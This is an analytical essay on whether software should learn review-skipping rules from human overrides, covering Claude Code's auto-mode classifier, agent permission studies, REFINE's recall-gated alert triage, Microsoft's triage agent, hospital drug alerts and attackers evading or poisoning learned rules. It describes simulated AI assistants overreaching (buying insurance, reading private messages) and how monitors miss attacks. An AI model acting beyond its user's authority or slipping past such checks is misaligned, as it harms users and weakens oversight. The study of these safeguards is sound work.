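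Anthropic lets organisations describe their trusted systems in ordinary prose, as they would to a new engineer. Better context can make the classifier stricter as well as more permissive. In a pilot with Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, including whether a repository was public, and its miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

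Writing such descriptions takes work, and Claude Code can now draft them. A setup command reads the project's files, the user's saved allow rules, and the hosts and program names in commands that Claude ran recently. It proposes a description that the user accepts or discards as a whole. The draft therefore depends partly on past approvals. If someone carelessly approved a command that named a server, that server could end up on the trusted list. The main safeguard is the person who accepts the draft, who may read it no more carefully than a permission prompt.

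Customers' experience is encouraging but hard to interpret. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about selected customers, reports that the classifier blocked something in roughly 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company. The article presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful without obstructing legitimate tasks. However, the figure does not separate correct blocks from false alarms, and a company worried that the classifier lacks local context would want that breakdown. One Gusto engineer turns auto mode off when he works on production infrastructure and checks each action by hand.

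### Rules that users write in advance

Users could also supply the criteria themselves, before any approvals exist to learn from. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven went beyond what the user had asked. This overreach ranged from buying $12 of travel insurance to reading private messages.

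One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on the actions a language model passed to them. A third group chose a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

| Design | Participants | Average prompts | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when prompted |
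|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Model review | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Users' own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points below that of people who approved every action and 14.5 points below that of the model-review group. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group later, without random assignment, but the pattern was similar among participants recruited at the start.

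The rules failed mainly because they left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, participants approved 133 at a prompt, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. For reading private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". A "never" rule there would have had no downside for the user, because every attempt was overreach, but participants could not have known that when they wrote the rule.

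Yan cannot say why this group approved more at the prompts. Selection may explain part of it, since people who chose "never" for private information saw no prompts about it, leaving more permissive participants to answer. Selection cannot explain the whole result, because the group also blocked less overreach in total. Some approvals may also have been sensible. All 31 participants in this group who received a prompt about phoning the airport to confirm a flight agreed to it, and many travellers would welcome the call.

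In the model-review group, the model flagged all seven overreach actions, along with three necessary ones, and passed them to the participants, who approved 46.1% of the overreach. Giving people the final decision therefore removed nearly half of the protection that the model's criteria had provided. Auto mode instead blocks a flagged action and tells the agent to find another way, bringing the user back only after repeated blocks. This design gains more from good criteria, but it also makes false alarms more harmful. Not every model can be expected to flag all the overreach, either. Yan cites an independent stress test with deliberately ambiguous instructions, in which automated permission systems missed some actions that exceeded the user's authority.

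Participants in all three groups, including those who blocked least, reported a strong sense of control. The simulated day had no real consequences and Yan's four categories were broad, so people with narrower rules and their own money at stake might commit themselves more often. To help them, Yan suggests that the software look for patterns in repeated answers. If a user keeps approving messages to the same person, the software could propose an "allow" rule for that recipient and keep asking about new ones. The user would have to confirm the rule, but Salerno and colleagues' warning about fatigue applies to that confirmation too.

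## The case for learning only under safety constraints

The third view is that a system should learn from reviewers' past decisions, which contain local knowledge that no fixed policy has, but that no update should go live if it would have missed a known threat.

Such a veto gives rejections far more weight than approvals. Without the veto, a segment at the refunds desk with 2,000 past requests and ten rejections qualifies for automatic approval, because approvals far outnumber rejections. With it, the ten rejections block the rule, however many approvals there are. The desk must either find a narrower segment that excludes the rejected requests or keep reviewing. The veto also makes sense because adopting a bad rule can do more harm than blocking a good one, since a bad update could let the same fraud through every day until somebody notices.

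Software teams already test new versions against old failures. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends that every update to an AI agent also be required to pass a set of tests based on past incidents. It concedes that stricter checks delay useful updates and suggests relaxing the checks for low-risk tools.

### How REFINE revises its procedure

REFINE, from Chen and colleagues at Baidu and East China Normal University, applies the veto to the written procedure its agent follows. A language model revises the procedure using batches of five from the 100 past alerts. REFINE selects missed threats first and false alarms second, and allows up to three rewrites per batch. It keeps a rewrite only if recall, the share of the batch's threats caught, is at least as high as in the best version so far, and either recall or accuracy improves.

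REFINE tests the best version from each batch on all 100 alerts if it caught every threat in that batch. At the end, a recall gate discards every version that missed any of the threats among the 100, and REFINE deploys the most accurate of the rest. If no version remains, all alerts go to people.

For example, one run used 100 alerts about programs that access stored login credentials, eight of which were threats. The first draft caught all eight but wrongly escalated 44 harmless alerts. A revision that trusted more programs raised accuracy from 56% to 86% but missed two threats. A later version reached 94% and missed one. The gate rejected it in favour of a version that set stricter conditions for trusting a program, which caught all eight threats and was 91% accurate.

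A simpler design would subtract points for each missed threat and choose the version with the highest score. Chen and colleagues argue that this works badly for written procedures, because a single edit can cut recall from 1.0 to 0.75 and no penalty strikes a sensible balance. This argument is weak for the final choice, since a large enough penalty would rank every version with a miss below every version without one, as the gate does. The argument is more convincing for the search. The final version in the credentials run was a revision of the one that missed a single threat, and a harsh penalty might have discarded that earlier version.

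REFINE therefore uses a lenient score to choose which versions to revise, and applies the gate separately. The score adds three points for dismissing a harmless alert and one for escalating a threat, and subtracts one for missing a threat. On the credentials alerts, a procedure that dismissed everything would score 268 points, more than the final version's 257, and only the gate rules it out.

### Results on later alerts

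Chen and colleagues tested REFINE on four types of alert from a large company. For each type, REFINE learned from 100 alerts and then triaged 150 that all came later. They compared it with the same agent without a learned procedure, and with two general methods, GEPA and ACE, which also rewrite an agent's instructions from feedback but have no recall gate. They ran each learning method three times and averaged the results.

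REFINE was the only method to reach recall 1.0 on all four learning sets, as its gate requires. On the later alerts, it reached recall 1.0 for three types.

| Alert type | Threats in later set | Recall, no learning | Recall, GEPA | Recall, ACE | Recall, REFINE | Harmless alerts closed by REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing email | 66 | 0.977 | 0.847 | 0.843 | 1.000 | 34% |
| Suspicious program running | 60 | 0.773 | 0.490 | 0.580 | 0.807 | 76% |
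| Access to credentials | 19 | 0.827 | 0.490 | 0.917 | 1.000 | 47% |
| Contact with an attacker's server | 5 | 1.000 | 0.933 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 98% |

The last column, calculated from the published accuracy and recall, shows how much extra work the caution creates. GEPA closed about 63% of the harmless phishing alerts, nearly twice REFINE's share, but missed about ten of the 66 threats.

REFINE's worst safety result was on alerts about suspicious programs, where it missed about 12 of 60 threats. The agent with no learned procedure missed about 14, ACE 25 and GEPA 31. Learning without the gate, as ACE and GEPA do, made the agent much more dangerous than not learning at all. REFINE avoided that damage but improved recall only slightly. A shortage of examples doesn't explain its misses, because the learning set for this type had 40 threats, compared with eight for credentials and nine for attacker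 contact.

On credentials alerts, REFINE kept its recall, but its accuracy fell from 0.907 on the learning set to 0.537 later. The share of harmless alerts it closed fell from about 90% to 47%. Chen and colleagues traced the drop to new software at the company. Nearly 88% of the later harmless alerts came from programs absent from the learning set, such as newly installed security tools. REFINE correctly dismissed 87.5% of the familiar programs but only 47.4% of the new ones, and sent the rest to analysts. It caught about three more credentials threats than the untrained agent but saved no more work, since the untrained agent closed about 51% of harmless alerts.

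The perfect scores are also based on few threats. With five threats and no misses, the true miss rate could be as high as 45% at 95% confidence. Even for phishing, it could reach about 4.4%, roughly three times the rate Sophos reports for AACT. Repeating the experiment three times doesn't narrow these ranges, because each run used the same alerts.

### What passing the gate proves

To check whether ACE had produced safe versions but failed to select them, Chen and colleagues applied REFINE's recall gate to every version ACE had generated. For phishing, none passed. For suspicious programs, versions that caught every threat in the learning set caught only 57.5% of later ones. Passing the gate is therefore weak evidence of future recall, and REFINE's better results must come partly from how it searches. When the researchers removed REFINE's opening summary of all 100 alerts, no run on suspicious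 programs produced a version that passed.

Part of the weakness is that REFINE tests each procedure on the same alerts a model used to write it. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), a study of agents that revise their own instructions, recommends testing updates on independent tasks instead. With eight threats, REFINE could hold back only a few for such a test.

Keeping threats from earlier periods would give the gate more cases to test against. Chen and colleagues decided against this because a gate that included threats the firewall now blocks would preserve obsolete rules. But when procedures are relearned only from the latest period, "known threat" means a recent one, so a new procedure could dismiss an attack last seen two years ago and still pass. A company could instead keep the old threats and ask an analyst to retire those that no longer matter, though this would take more human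 work.

Two assumptions in Chen and colleagues' threat model limit the results further. One is that the labels are analysts' operational decisions, so an alert counts as a known threat only if somebody escalated it. At the refunds desk, the gate would test a new rule only against the 160 frauds that reviewers rejected. The log records the other 40 as approvals, so the rule would raise its measured accuracy by approving them. It could approve all 40 and still have a measured recall of 1.0, although its true recall would be 0.8.

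The other assumption is that nobody has manipulated the alerts used for learning or their labels. Chen and colleagues also leave out attackers who shape alerts to exploit gaps in the procedure. REFINE's results therefore cover ordinary change at a company but not attacks.

After deployment, finding even one missed threat in spot checks of closed alerts triggers relearning. These checks find a miss only after it has happened, and only if the person checking recognises the threat. The experiments cover one round of learning for each alert type, so they don't show whether relearning would have repaired the procedure for suspicious programs.

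### Analyst approval at Microsoft

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) lists explicit user approval and organisational policy, alone or in combination, as alternatives to an automatic test as the gate. Microsoft relies mainly on a person's approval in its Security Alert Triage Agent, which closes alerts it classifies as false alarms and leaves the rest for analysts. The agent also handles some cloud and identity alerts, but it learns from feedback only on email and collaboration alerts, such as employees' reports of suspected phishing.

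This agent learns from an override only if the analyst chooses to teach it. According to Microsoft's documentation, an analyst who disagrees with a verdict changes the classification and gives a reason, which the software records for audit. If the analyst also selects an option to teach the agent, the software turns the reason into a general lesson, such as a rule that emails from benefits providers must come from one particular domain. It checks that the lesson is relevant and does not conflict with earlier feedback, and shows the analyst a preview. If the analyst saves the lesson, the agent uses it as supporting evidence when it classifies similar emails.

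Anyone whose permissions at least match the agent's can teach it. For email, these include permission to manage alerts and read message content. The analyst who proposes a lesson also approves it. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends separating those powers, so that nobody certifies their own update. Microsoft's partial substitute is the Security Administrator, who can later reject a lesson and stop the agent from using it. Administrators have to reject lessons one at a time, and a bad lesson affects verdicts until an administrator notices it.

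When new feedback conflicts with an earlier lesson, the software does not add it to the agent's memory. The analyst can reword the feedback, or a Security Administrator can reject the earlier lesson so that the analyst can try again. The earlier lesson stays in use unless it is rejected. This prevents one analyst from quietly reversing a colleague's lesson, but it also protects the earlier lesson even if it is wrong.

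REFINE does not guard against hurried clicks, but in Microsoft's design a click becomes a lesson only if the analyst also writes a reason and saves the result. Even a careful analyst can write a lesson that is too broad, though, and Microsoft's documentation describes no test of new lessons against past phishing emails. Combining the two designs would let the analyst see, before saving a lesson, which confirmed attacks it would have dismissed.

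Feedback may also push Microsoft's agent towards leniency. Because the agent closes emails it classifies as harmless, analysts mostly see the ones it classifies as malicious. They therefore have far more chances to correct false alarms than missed attacks.

Showing analysts the closed emails would be of limited help, because seeing the agent's verdict can lead them to miss attacks. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a Microsoft experiment with 167 security analysts, some of whom saw the agent's verdicts and explanations. Each queue included a phishing email that the researchers had paired with a false "not malicious" verdict and a plausible reason. Analysts who saw the verdict missed 46% of these attacks, compared with 17% for analysts who worked without the agent. Bono concludes that analysts gain little by reviewing emails the agent has cleared.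 For a system that learns from corrections, however, it may be better to have people check closed emails without seeing the verdict. The experiment did not test learning from feedback, so the drift towards leniency remains a prediction.

### Agreement between judges

Another possible constraint is to require two independent judgements before a system learns anything. Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, tested this on a system that decides whether an AI agent's actions may proceed. The system learns from language models' verdicts rather than human overrides, so the results are only indirect evidence about learned skip rules. On 98 cases where harmful and harmless actions look alike, a model without stored examples was 70% accurate. Adding a memory of its own past verdicts raised accuracy to only 72%. When the memory held only verdicts on which two models agreed, accuracy rose to 84%, and the share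 of stored verdicts that were correct rose from 70% to 97%.

However, 38% of the possible examples never entered the memory. Both models came from Anthropic, so they may make the same mistakes. AgentTrust's main safety rule guarantees that the system never blocks a harmless action outright, though it may still issue a warning or ask for review. REFINE's rule addresses the opposite error. Requiring two analysts to agree could help with Microsoft's self-approved lessons, but Yang's small simulation can't show how much.

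### The price of rejecting updates

A strict gate is useful only if some worthwhile updates can pass it. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026), a report from the developers of the health assistant Kicker, tested a gate for approving changes to an assistant's written instructions. It ran each version at least five times, because a language model can behave safely in one run and unsafely in the next. An update had to stay below a set level of risk, be no riskier than the current version and remain useful. A confirmed unauthorised disclosure in certain test cases blocked the update even if a repair had fixed the problem.

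The gate rejected 20 of 21 attempts, 12 for risk and 8 for lost usefulness. This is weak evidence of how often it would reject ordinary updates, because the researchers deliberately wrote risky changes, such as telling the assistant to share requested mailbox details and ask fewer questions. The benefit was clearest with a small model, Qwen3-14B. Under its original instructions, the assistant broke a rule in 21 of 140 simulated attacks. Adopting the two risky changes without a gate would have raised that to 39 and 55.

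Keeping the original instructions avoided the increase, but adding one handwritten rule about the owner's authority reduced the violations to 17. A fixed rule may work at least as well as a tested update for limits that people can state in advance, such as never sharing private data without permission. The case for learning under constraints is stronger for knowledge that nobody can write down in advance, such as which alerts a company's new software will set off.

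## Whether past overrides are reliable lessons

Reviewers may override a decision because they judged the case harmless, or only because they habitually let such cases through. The log looks the same either way, so a model trained on it learns both the judgement and the habit. Suppose reviewers at the refunds desk fall behind one Friday and approve anything that fits "known customer, small amount". The model learns that shortcut along with what the reviewers know about fraud, and applies it on quiet days too. It also learns to repeat their mistakes, such as approving a kind of fraud that nobody on the team can recognise.

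One defence is that a company may set its own standards. Chen and colleagues, who built REFINE, treat disagreement between analysts as a difference in standards, not error, because analysts with different priorities may reasonably escalate different alerts. That is fair for deciding which alerts deserve an analyst's time. But whether an intruder was in the network is a matter of fact, and a dismissal can be wrong even if every colleague would have dismissed the alert.

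### A segment that looks safe

Suppose the refunds desk receives 10,000 requests a month, and 4,000 of them are small claims from known customers. Forty of those claims are fraudulent, and reviewers catch 10 of them.

| | Requests | Frauds | Caught | Catch rate | Approval rate | Fraud rate implied by log | True fraud rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small claims, known customers | 4,000 | 40 | 10 | 25% | 99.75% | 0.25% | 1% |
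| Everything else | 6,000 | 160 | 150 | 93.75% | 97.5% | 2.5% | 2.67% |
| Whole desk | 10,000 | 200 | 160 | 80% | 98.4% | 1.6% | 2% |

The segment's approval rate is above the 99.5% bar, so it qualifies to skip review. Judging by the log, 0.25% of its requests are fraudulent, but the true rate is 1%. The desk's average catch rate of 80% hides the problem because reviewers do very well on all other requests.

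The share of requests that reviewers reject is r × p, the catch rate times the true fraud rate. It can be low because fraud is rare or because reviewers miss it, and the log does not record which. The bar is therefore easier to pass in segments where reviewers miss more fraud. Where they catch 93.75% of fraud, a segment passes only if at most about 0.53% of its requests are fraudulent. Where they catch 25%, it can pass with 2%, which is the average for the whole desk.

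At first, skipping this segment lets through only ten more frauds a month, the ones reviewers were catching, since the other 30 were already getting through. If a review costs £2, then by the formula from the refunds example, reviewing the segment pays only when the average fraud exceeds £800. But if reviewers caught as much fraud here as elsewhere, at the same cost per review, reviewing would pay once the average fraud exceeded about £213. When the average loss is between those amounts, following the log would mean abandoning reviews that the desk would do better to improve.

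Skipping this segment would shorten the queue, but the segment contains a fifth of the fraud, so reviewers would have to catch every fraud in the remaining requests just to match the current total of 160. A manager who assumed that the average catch rate of 80% applied to this segment would infer from its ten rejections that it held only 12 or 13 frauds, and would conclude that catching about 85% of the remaining fraud was enough to match that total.

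A model that imitates the log perfectly approves the 30 missed frauds and scores 100% for accuracy. A better model that also stopped 20 of them would score only 99.5% in this segment, so a company that chose between the two by accuracy would pick the worse one.

More data of the same kind would not expose the mistake. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* concludes that observational data alone cannot reveal label bias in medical records, and that finding it usually takes experts who re-examine cases, or a comparison with other outcomes. Reviewers' decisions are labels that individuals assign at their own discretion. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, advises those who document a dataset to highlight such labels as being at high risk of bias.

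### How skipping removes the evidence

Once the desk stops reviewing the segment, the log no longer gains even the ten rejections a month, because only reviewed cases receive a verdict. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) analyses this problem. D'Amour writes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025) that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision system it is meant to improve.

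*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives the common example of bail, where a court can observe whether a defendant fails to appear only if a judge has released that person. The refunds desk is closer to the child maltreatment hotline in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). There, the outcome becomes known only if a worker decides that a call needs further attention, so a call wrongly screened out leaves no evidence of the mistake.

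*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) expresses the gap as Y = ZY\*, where Y\* is the true outcome, Z is 1 if somebody observes it and 0 otherwise, and Y is what the data contain. The refunds desk needs one more factor, because a reviewer can look at a fraud and miss it:

logged rejection = Z × R × Y\*

The log records a fraudulent request as rejected only if a person reviews it and recognises the fraud. When reviewers see every request, the log understates fraud only by the cases they fail to recognise. When they skip a segment, the log shows no rejections there, however much fraud there is.

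The approval rate used to refit the rule depends on how the software logs automatic approvals. If it counts them as ordinary approvals, after three months without human review the segment has 16,000 requests and only ten rejections, so its approval rate rises to 99.94% even though no one has looked at a new case. If the software leaves automatic approvals out, the rate stays at 99.75%. Either way, fraud in the segment could rise from 1% to 5% without changing the log. This creates a feedback loop because the rule's automatic approvals prevent the human reviews that could correct it.

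Statistical methods can often correct for missing labels, but *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that they commonly assume every case had some chance of being labelled. For example, if people review one in ten requests of a certain kind, an analyst can count each reviewed request ten times. A skip rule reduces the chance of review to zero, so the analyst has no reviewed requests to count. Random review of skipped cases is meant to restore that chance.

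In the bail problem, released and detained defendants who look alike in the records may also differ because a judge may notice something in court that the data omit. A skip rule avoids this complication because it selects cases only by recorded features. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* derives exact estimates by assuming both that selection does not depend on hidden information and that every kind of case has a chance of selection. A skip rule satisfies the first assumption but completely violates the second.

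Security software can make a dismissal equally final. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, a language model makes the final decision on each alert, and its instructions include a warning that a "false positive" verdict closes the alert, possibly with no further human review. To reach that verdict, the model needs either evidence of a benign explanation or an alert with no sign of attack tools, reconnaissance or unusual behaviour. Failing to find other suspicious events is not enough. An ordinary log doesn't show whether the analyst who dismissed an alert applied a standard like this.

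### Overrides of drug-safety alerts

The best evidence on whether overrides are sound comes from hospitals. Prescribing software logs each alert and the clinician's response, and a pharmacist can later check that response against the patient's record. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) covers two hospitals in Saudi Arabia, where clinicians overrode 95.2% of 4.4 million medication alerts between June 2015 and December 2017. Two assessors examined 307 overrides and judged 79.5% appropriate.

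Warnings about duplicate drugs made up four-fifths of all alerts, but the sample included similar numbers of most alert types. Weighting each type by its share of the overrides raises the proportion of appropriate overrides to about 87%, though this proportion varied widely between types.

| Alert type | Alerts overridden | Overrides assessed | Judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose range | 97.8% | 36 | 88.9% |
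| Drug interaction | 97.3% | 37 | 83.8% |
| Duplicate drug | 94.7% | 37 | 86.5% |
| Drug allergy | 91.3% | 37 | 62.2% |
| New drug allergy | 49.3% | 37 | 43.2% |

A rule that silenced every alert type with an override rate above 90% would silence drug-allergy warnings, even though the assessors disagreed with 14 of the 37 allergy overrides they examined. The override rate for these warnings is only a few points below that for duplicate-drug warnings, where a mistake is usually less dangerous. The samples are small, so the true share of appropriate allergy overrides could be about 15 points higher or lower. In a pilot used to develop its criteria, the team judged only 59% of 92 overrides appropriate. The study did not measure whether inappropriate overrides harmed patients.

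Who judges the override also matters. The review *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* reports that inpatient studies repeatedly find override rates above 90% for allergy alerts, and that prescribers judged most of those overrides appropriate. A prescriber asked to assess an override may be defending a habit, whereas the assessors in Saudi Arabia had no such stake in the decision.

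Physicians can have a low overall error rate and still respond badly to the alerts that matter. In a chart review, *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, only 7.3% of alerts were clinically appropriate, and physicians responded inappropriately to 6% of all alerts. Nearly two-thirds of those inappropriate responses were to appropriate alerts, so physicians mishandled roughly half of the appropriate alerts. The review suggests habitual overriding as an explanation. It rated physicians' responses and noted a small number of alerts with unintended adverse consequences, but did not compare patients' health with and without the alerts.

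Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied why 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York overrode alerts. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients or visits made no measurable difference, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time.

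These results complicate the claim that busy people stop paying attention. Dismissing a repeated warning about the same patient may be good judgement, and the study did not check individual decisions or patient harm. But the number of other reminders has little to do with whether a particular one is right. Ancker and colleagues also found that nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as physicians to accept drug alerts, after accounting for factors such as how ill their patients were. A model trained on these responses would learn partly from how many alerts appeared and who saw them.

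### Models that predict clinicians' responses

Several teams have trained models to hide alerts that clinicians would probably override. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue*, used 6,453 prescriptions that had triggered alerts at a teaching hospital in Taiwan. Their best model, a neural network, would score a random accepted alert higher than a random overridden one about 94% of the time. At the cutoff they used, it recognised 87% of accepted alerts and would have hidden the other 13%.

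Poly and colleagues' model took as inputs the patient's diagnosis, the drug, and the identities of the physician and department, so it could learn that a particular doctor tends to reject alerts, whatever the risk to the patient. They suggest hiding alerts that the physician would probably reject, or showing them less intrusively, and emailing each physician a weekly report of all alerts. They measured how well the model predicted clicks, but not whether patients would have been safer.

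A larger test by Liu and others in 2022 used nearly 3.5 million alerts from a university medical centre in the United States. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best model would have filtered out 54% of alerts while keeping at least 99% of those that users had followed. That result is impressive only if users' responses were right, because the score also rewards the model for hiding an allergy warning that somebody wrongly overrode. This study also predicted responses and did not measure harm.

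Graafsma and colleagues reviewed ten studies of AI and medication alerts. None tested its model on outside data, and only two put a system into hospital practice. Both systems predicted prescription errors, not whether clinicians would override an alert. At a hospital in Israel, one system raised alerts on 0.4% of prescriptions, compared with 37.1% for the older software, and 85% of its alerts were clinically relevant, compared with 16%. A system can therefore interrupt clinicians less often without imitating their overrides. The studies reported results such as alert counts, relevance and prediction accuracy, but not injuries avoided.

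The closest thing to a live test of learning from overrides concerned reminders about shingles vaccination. *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* (Chen, Chokshi and colleagues, 2020) describes a system at a large academic hospital network in New York. Every day it retrained on clinicians' responses and scored the next day's appointments, aiming to suppress the reminder for the lower-scoring half. The input that carried the most weight in the decision to suppress was each clinician's past rate of interacting with reminders, which ranged from 0% to 92%.

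The hospital switched the system on and off in alternate weeks for six weeks. The system suppressed 43.7% of reminders, and clinicians ordered an average of 326 vaccines a week with it on and 331 with it off. The difference was not statistically significant, but three weeks in each condition are too few to rule out a 10% fall in orders. Vaccine orders are more closely tied to patients' health than clicks are, but the researchers did not measure cases of shingles or other harm.

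Chen, Chokshi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how clinicians would have responded to the suppressed reminders. The weeks with the system off helped, because clinicians saw every reminder again. If a hospital ran such a system continuously, it would have to avoid counting suppressed reminders as ignored ones, or each suppression would become evidence for the next. Patients might also lose reminders because of their doctor's habits. The system is more likely to suppress a reminder for a patient whose doctor ignores them all, even though that patient may need it more than someone whose doctor responds to most of them.

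A more recent paper, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, warns that models that rely on user responses may perpetuate poor clinical decisions. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, people approved most of the clearly dangerous commands, which suggests that the concern also applies outside medicine.

### Whether analysts can explain their decisions

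If overrides come from judgement, reviewers should often be able to say what made a case harmless. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested this with 12 full-time analysts at a European security operations centre. The analysts had access to the necessary tools and reviewed six cases built from real alarms at that centre, deciding whether each alarm was true or false and explaining why in their own words. They were correct 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. Neither expertise nor self-confidence indicated whose explanations would be accurate.

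Supporters of learning from past decisions can read this as further evidence that much of what reviewers know is hard to write down. On this reading, the 83% matters more than the 39%, and a model should copy what analysts do instead of relying on the rules they state.

The results could also mean that analysts use shortcuts that happen to work on common cases. One of the six cases involved port scanning, in which a computer probes others for ways to connect. The source was the company's own vulnerability scanner, which an analyst could confirm in the company's equipment register. An analyst who dismissed the alarm just because the address was internal would have been right, but the same reasoning would also dismiss an attacker scanning from a hijacked office computer. The log would show the same label whether or not the analyst had checked the register, so a model trained on it could not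 distinguish the two reasons.

Moosmann and colleagues studied only one centre and do not claim that their results apply elsewhere. A poor explanation also does not prove a poor decision process, since people may describe their reasoning badly. Still, poor explanations are a problem for systems that learn from them as well as from verdicts. Microsoft's triage agent, for example, turns an analyst's written reason into a lesson for later emails. If the verdict is right but the reason is wrong, the agent may learn a rule that fails on the next case.

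### Repairing labels with reasons and outcomes

Supporters can reply that a company can learn from more than the override itself. Reviewers can record why they overrode a flag, and later events may show whether they were right. The company can then correct its labels, or discard doubtful ones, before it fits the rule.

Recorded reasons can distinguish overrides that look the same in the log. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Why do users override alerts?*, counted 85,886 comments on alerts in one year at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Clinicians who overrode a flu vaccine alert wrote comments such as "patient declined", "out of season" and "defer to primary team". The last comment means that the alert reached the wrong person, not that it was unnecessary. A model trained only on the clicks might learn to suppress an alert that the hospital should have redirected.

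Comments can also expose faulty alerts. In earlier work that Liu, McCoy and colleagues cite, clinicians often overrode a suggestion to give insulin and commented "patient is already on insulin". Researchers traced these overrides to a logical error that made the software miss some previous doses. Another team trained a model to pick out important comments and used those comments to find malfunctions in 26% of alert rules. Repairing such faults removes needless alerts without assuming that every past override was correct.

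Reading thousands of comments takes time, so Liu, McCoy and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise the comments on eight alerts. Five experts rated its summaries more complete than those by two physicians (3.4 out of 5, compared with 2.7) and equally accurate. The study did not test whether changes based on the summaries made alerts safer or prevented harm.

Many logs contain no useful reasons to summarise. Clinicians at the Saudi hospitals selected no reason for 37.7% of overrides. For another 43.4%, they selected "physician approved override", which only restates what happened. They typed a comment for about 0.3% of overrides, and 68% of those comments were nonsense, such as "Gjgfh". Requiring a reason may therefore add text to the logs without making them more informative.

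Later outcomes can help show whether an override was correct without relying on the reviewer's explanation or habits. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* uses records of drugs that patients have tolerated. If a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy has since taken amoxicillin, a related drug, without a reaction, a later allergy alert for amoxicillin is probably false.

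Outcome data is also incomplete. When a prescriber heeds an allergy alert and withholds the drug, the hospital may never learn whether the alert was right. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* tries to fill such gaps by combining outcomes with expert decisions, relying on the experts where they are consistent with one another. In simulations with selective labels, the combined method performed best in every case except a known failure mode. Missing outcomes still reduced the accuracy of the combined method and every other method except the one trained only on human decisions.

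Relying on agreement among experts is promising when they agree because they are right. If they share a blind spot, their agreement makes the wrong label look more trustworthy.

The refunds desk could also use outcomes that do not depend on review. If the warehouse opens every returned parcel, it can find empty boxes even in segments where the rule skips review, and those findings could be used to correct the rule. But a customer who falsely claims that a parcel never arrived sends nothing back to open. If the 30 missed frauds are of that kind, the desk may have to rely on people to examine some of the skipped claims, and its reviewers recognise only one in four of the frauds in this segment.

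## How attackers use a learned rule or change what it learns

A learned skip rule picks up the mistakes of honest reviewers. An attacker can exploit those mistakes (evasion) or make the rule learn new ones (poisoning). How serious this is depends on how much the attacker gains and how much money or effort the attack takes.

In a complete attack, software learns a skip rule from reviewers' overrides, an attacker exploits or distorts the rule, and somebody suffers a loss. Each case below lacks at least one of these parts, such as a rule learned from overrides or a measured loss.

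### What evasion is worth

When the refunds desk reviews every claim, a false £20 claim earns a fraudster (1 − r) × £20 on average, where r is the share of fraud that reviewers catch. Reviewers catch 93.75% of fraud outside the segment of small claims from known customers, so the average false claim earns £1.25. Once the desk stops reviewing that segment, a false claim in it earns the full £20, 16 times as much. Fraudsters who were already using the segment gain far less, because reviewers caught only a quarter of their claims and their average rises from £15 to £20. The larger danger is that the skip rule draws fraud into the segment from the desk's other claims.

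To get into the segment, a fraudster must keep the claim small and make it from an account that the shop treats as a known customer. The fraudster could shop honestly for a few months, or buy or steal an established account. If the account costs £60, three successful claims cover it, and later claims are profit until somebody notices the fraud.

Such a move would also change what the desk learns. Reviewers currently reject 150 of the 6,000 monthly requests outside the segment, an approval rate of 97.5%. Suppose 130 of the 160 frauds among those requests move into the skipped segment. Reviewers would then see 5,870 requests and reject about 28, so the approval rate would rise to just over 99.5%. The remaining requests would then also qualify to skip review, although total fraud had not changed.

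Fraudsters would first have to work out which claims the desk skips, but they can find clues in how the shop behaves. If a refund arrives within seconds, a person probably did not review it. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), which describes Google's experience with abuse of its products, reports that attackers constantly probe automated filters. Underground services test malicious files against antivirus products and disguise any that are detected. One spammer filled a hidden part of his emails with the names of many reputable websites, hoping that Gmail's filter would classify the messages as legitimate.

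### Malware disguised as a trusted game

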